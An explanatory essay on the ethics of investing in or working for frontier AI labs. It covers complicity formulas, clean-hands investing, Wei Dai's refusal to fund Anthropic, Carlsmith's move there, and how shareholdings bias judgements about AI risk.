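Lepora and Goodin's *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013) treats complicity as a matter of degree. Their later summary, *On complicity and compromise* (2017), defines it as a causal or potentially causal secondary contribution to somebody else's wrong. Gang members who plan and carry out a bank robbery together are joint wrongdoers and bear full responsibility. A friend who knows about the robbery but contributes nothing to it is not complicit, even if he behaves badly. An investor can therefore be complicit only if the lab does wrong, and is not complicit if the risk the lab imposes on everyone is acceptable.

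*Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* sets out their formula for how much blame an accomplice deserves:

blame = (R × B × C) + (R × S)

R is the accomplice's responsibility, which depends on whether they acted freely, knew they were contributing, and knew the wrongdoer's act was wrong. B is how bad that act was, C is the size and closeness of the contribution, and S is how far the accomplice shared the wrongdoer's purpose. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint contributes a great deal to the robbery, but she has no choice, so R is zero and she bears no blame.

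C depends partly on what Lepora and Goodin call centrality. They consider all the ways the wrong might happen, weight each by its probability, and calculate the share in which the contribution is necessary. Suppose that if a new lab's first backer refused, there is a 60% chance that another would fund it instead. The first backer's money is then necessary in 40% of cases. The chance that somebody else would have paid lowers centrality, but rarely to zero.

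The table applies the formula to three kinds of investor in a lab that does wrong. The numbers are invented, with B set at 10, and only the order of the results is very informative.

| Investor | R | C | S | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founder's backer | 0.9 | 0.4 | 3 | 6.3 |
| Buyer at the public offering | 0.8 | 0.001 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Index-fund saver | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0 | 0.0001 |

An investor who backs the founders has met them, read their plans and wants them to succeed. Someone who buys shares at the offering is easy to replace but can't claim ignorance, because Anthropic's prospectus warned of existential risk. A saver may not know that their fund owns shares in the company, and an employer may have chosen the fund. Ignorance is an excuse only if it is reasonable, since people can be complicit in a harm they should have known about.

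A very small part in a terrible wrong can be worse than a large part in a minor one. If the wrong is as bad as risking human extinction, B might be 10,000 instead of 10. The saver's blame would still be only 0.1, but the blame of the buyer at the offering would rise from 0.8 to 8.8, nearly all of it from a contribution that had looked negligible.

C also depends on how close a contribution is to the harm and whether it can be reversed. Closer contributions weigh more, so the 2021 money from the founder's backer might weigh less than money that paid for the training run that ended in disaster. Neither the backer nor the buyer at the offering can get money back from the lab, since selling the shares only passes them to someone else.

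Lepora and Goodin also think that complicity can be the right choice when it is the only way to achieve a greater good, as when aid workers give supplies to a warlord because people will otherwise starve. In their view the workers still do something wrong, but they choose the lesser evil. Someone who finances the most careful lab could defend the investment this way, but the defence works only if nothing less compromising, such as a gift to independent safety researchers, would do as much good.

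### The case against clean hands

Many ethical investors want to avoid any involvement in wrongdoing. *Investing and Intentions in Financial Markets* (Mildenberger, 2019) cites a study in which 84% of ethical investors wished to avoid harmful companies and 69% wanted their investments to be ethically clean.

In *The Ethics of Investing*, the philosopher Joakim Sandberg criticises this approach as too rigid, because it often rests on absolute rules that would leave almost nothing to invest in. An absolute rule against having a stake in Anthropic, for instance, would also rule out shares in Amazon and Google, which own 28% of it between them, and any pension fund that holds either company. Sandberg also thinks avoidance is ineffective, since one investor controls too little money to change what a company does. He thinks individuals who try to persuade companies to reform achieve just as little.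 One alternative he defends is to invest for the highest returns and give them to good causes.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Money and Finance* distinguishes three objections to investing: that investors harm people or help others to do so, that it is wrong to profit from wrongdoing, and that investing expresses support for wrongdoing. Sandberg's point about ineffectiveness is a good reply to the first objection but not to the other two, because a person can profit from something, or express approval of it, without affecting it.

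Profiting from a wrong is not always objectionable, though. A glazier who replaces shop windows after a riot makes money from the riot and does nothing wrong. A lab shareholder's profit is harder to defend, because it depends on the lab's success and gives the shareholder a reason to hope the lab carries on. Giving the profit away, as Sandberg suggests, removes most of the personal gain but doesn't withdraw the approval that the investment expressed.

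### Why Wei Dai declined

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has long written about AI risk, turned down an invitation to join Anthropic's first funding round, which he recalled as valuing the company at $1 billion. When he discussed this online in 2025, Anthropic was planning a round at a $170 billion valuation, so his refusal had already cost him a large potential profit.

He didn't want to signal that starting another AI lab was a good idea, or that he thought its leaders were likely to be careful enough. Anthropic had invited several people known for worrying about AI, and he suspected that it wanted their implicit endorsement. He also didn't want to be personally involved in work that he thought would increase existential risk, and he feared that owning shares would bias what he thought and said about the company.

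Dai rejected the idea that Anthropic had invited worried people to invest so that they could hold it to account, because, as he remembered the terms, investors like him would have no votes. Their money would go into a pooled vehicle whose manager would vote for them, and Dai did not know the manager as someone very concerned about existential risk. Anthropic explained that start-ups often use this arrangement. Dai accepted that but pointed out that the company could have let investors direct their own votes.

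Another participant objected that Dai could have invested and announced that he didn't endorse the company. His money was trivial beside the other sources of funding, so his refusal did not make the founders any poorer. A critic replied that companies tend not to let investors who criticise them join later funding rounds, and claimed that most of Anthropic's early staff joined because people who worried about safety seemed to endorse it. If the critic is right, Dai's approval mattered more to the company than his money, and a venture capitalist could have supplied the money but not the approval.

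Nagell, in *Investor responsibility and Norway's Government Pension Fund*, argues that investors should consider the symbolic effects of their decisions as well as the risk of complicity. Those effects also depend on who is investing. People notice when a state fund or a well-known critic of AI buys into a lab, but not when a schoolteacher's pension fund tracks an index.

### Choosing for everyone who reasons alike

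Tallinn still believed that Anthropic would have found the money elsewhere, but Dai's refusal led him to accept as fair the criticism that he should judge the policy he was following when he invested, and not just his own act. He had in mind functional decision theory, which tells agents to choose as though they were deciding for everyone who reasons the same way. For example, two copies of a program in a prisoner's dilemma will make the same move, so each does better by cooperating. If worried investors reason similarly enough, each should ask what would happen if all of them financed labs.

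Dai, whose refusal had prompted the concession, did not accept this reasoning. He said he was very confused about how to apply such theories in practice, but his best guess was that human choices are hardly linked in the way the theories require. People differ in their risk tolerance, ethics and guesses about AI. The only people whose decisions truly follow the same reasoning as Tallinn's might be copies of him in other possible universes.

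The effect of Tallinn's choice depends heavily on how closely other investors' choices are linked to his. Suppose 20 other worried investors face the same choice. If all of them will do whatever he does, he is in effect deciding for 21 people. If there is only a 5% chance that each one's choice follows his, he is deciding for himself and, on average, one other person. Investors who see no danger in AI would not follow his reasoning, and they could replace the money the worried ones withheld.

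Dai's doubt is convincing as a point about decision theory, but it doesn't affect the more familiar moral idea that it is unfair to rely on the restraint of others. People who object to littering ask what would happen if everyone did it, without supposing that one person's choice controls everyone else's. This idea is hard to apply to investors because it isn't clear who counts as "everyone". If all investors refused to finance the labs, the labs would run short of money, but if only those who feared a catastrophe refused, the labs would raise money from people who didn't fear one.

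### Working for a lab one fears

Carlsmith, who set out the six-step argument about power-seeking AI, faced a choice much like George's when he left Open Philanthropy in November 2025 to help design Claude's character at Anthropic. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he puts the chance that technology like Anthropic's will destroy humanity's entire future in double digits. He thinks that Anthropic itself might cause the catastrophe, and that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone. In his view, the benefits of a superintelligence don't currently justify building one, and the only thing that could is the prospect that somebody else will build it anyway.

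He took the job because he thought it might be the best way for him to help the transition to advanced AI go well. He also thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, for example by studying dangerous behaviour in its models and publishing the results, though he is less sure of this than he would like. But he thinks a person can do good even at a harmful company, so he doesn't treat that question as decisive. Roughly speaking, a new employee strengthens whatever the company is already doing, which is bad if the company does more harm than good. The employee's own work can outweigh this if it pushes in a better direction.

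This defence helps an investor much less. Carlsmith can choose to work on Claude's character rather than on making Claude more capable, and he can resign if the work goes badly. A shareholder's money pays for whatever the lab decides to do. So an investor who thinks the lab as a whole does more harm than good can't argue that their money is particularly useful, unless it comes with real influence.

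Carlsmith also worried that joining Anthropic would signal too much approval, so he published a blunt account of his fears. An investor could do the same, but Carlsmith negotiated the freedom to write about AI before he joined. Anthropic's first investors might have expected to be shut out of the next funding round if they publicly attacked the company.

### When being right costs money

Shareholders gain if other people believe that the risk is low or that a pause would be unwise, and they have an incentive to believe it themselves. This bias is a harm separate from any effect the money has on the lab. Buying shares from another investor may add nothing to the lab's funds, but it biases the buyer as much as buying new shares would.

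The conflict of interest grows with the share of a person's wealth at stake. If Anthropic makes up 2% of an index fund and loses half its value, someone with $10,000 in the fund loses $100, which is unlikely to change their view of superintelligence. A researcher with $2 million in Anthropic shares would lose $1 million. Her bias also does more damage if she advises a government or tests models for the company. Savers' small stakes could still matter in politics, because a government might hesitate to order a pause that would lower the value of millions of pensions.

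Carlsmith accepted shares in Anthropic as part of his pay, and several readers of his essay criticised him for it. One thought that someone who evaluates Claude should not stand to lose huge sums if the evaluation finds that further training is unsafe. Another Anthropic employee replied that the value of his shares hardly influenced him, and that his friends and his high-status job probably biased him far more. A sceptical reader answered that people are not aware of everything that influences them. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real. He decided to keep the shares for now, partly because he could give money away and partly for his and his family's security, and said he might give them up later.

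Disclosure is the easiest remedy for a shareholder's bias. It lets listeners discount what she says, but they won't know by how much, and it doesn't remove the bias. If she calls for a pause, disclosure can even help her case, because colleagues who also own shares may take her more seriously when they know she is arguing against her own financial interest.

People can also commit their shares to charity through a foundation or a donor-advised fund, an account whose money can go only to charities. This removes most of the selfish motive to keep the share price high but may strengthen an unselfish one. According to a comment on Carlsmith's essay, Anthropic matches early employees' donations three to one, on up to half of their shares. Suppose an employee with $4 million in shares pledges $2 million, and the company adds another $6 million in shares. If the price then halves, she loses $1 million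 and her chosen charities lose $4 million. Someone who cares deeply about those charities may find it harder to support a pause after making such a pledge.

Selling the shares removes the financial conflict more completely than disclosure or a pledge. It doesn't remove the influence of friends at the company, and the seller may want the shares to fall to prove her decision right. Selling also gives up later profits that could have gone to charity, which may be too much to give up for someone whose main contribution is money. But if she mainly contributes an independent judgement of whether a model is safe, keeping the shares puts that independence at risk.

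### What the investor believes

Sandberg's *Should I invest with my conscience?* (2007) examines the idea that investors' own moral views give them reasons to avoid certain businesses. If so, two people can buy the same shares and only one of them does wrong. Suppose one buyer expects Anthropic to cause a catastrophe and thinks it wrong for the company to continue, but buys because she expects the price to double first. She acts against her own judgement for money. The other has read the arguments, thinks the danger is science fiction, and buys because he likes the product. If he is wrong, his money does as much harm as hers, but he has made a mistake rather than knowingly contributed to a wrong.

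Investing in an AI lab while fearing AI isn't always hypocritical. An investor may expect a catastrophe from AI in general but sincerely believe that a careful lab makes it less likely. She is then acting on her judgement, although she has more reason than most to check that the belief isn't just convenient.

In Lepora and Goodin's formula, knowledge raises responsibility. This can make the woman who thought about the danger more to blame than a buyer who never bothered to, which may seem perverse. But people can't stay innocent by not reading the prospectus, because they can also be to blame for what they should have known. The neighbour has an excuse only if he formed his view honestly. If he stopped reading about AI risk when his shares began to rise, his excuse is much weaker.

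Even an honest mistake can leave a person with duties. Someone who campaigns in good faith for a politician who then does terrible things in office is less guilty than the politician, but should still help to put things right. Similarly, a sceptical investor who made a fortune from a lab that went on to harm people might owe some of it to any surviving victims.

Many people in the field fall between believers and sceptics. In an online discussion, one Anthropic employee who works on making models more capable said he thought his work reduced existential risk, but he saw about a 25% chance that it was a horrible mistake. Whether someone with that belief should carry on depends on how the possible harm compares with the possible benefit. If the work has a 75% chance of doing one unit of good and a 25% chance of doing three units of harm, the expected good and harm are equal. If the possible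 harm is ten units instead, the work does 1.75 units of net harm on average, even though it would probably help. Financing a lab can likewise do harm on average, even if the investor is fairly confident that the lab does good.

An investor's beliefs can also change after she buys shares. If a sceptic buys shares in November and by March has come to expect a catastrophe, she did not act against her judgement when she bought them. From March onwards, she acts against it for as long as she keeps them only for the profit.
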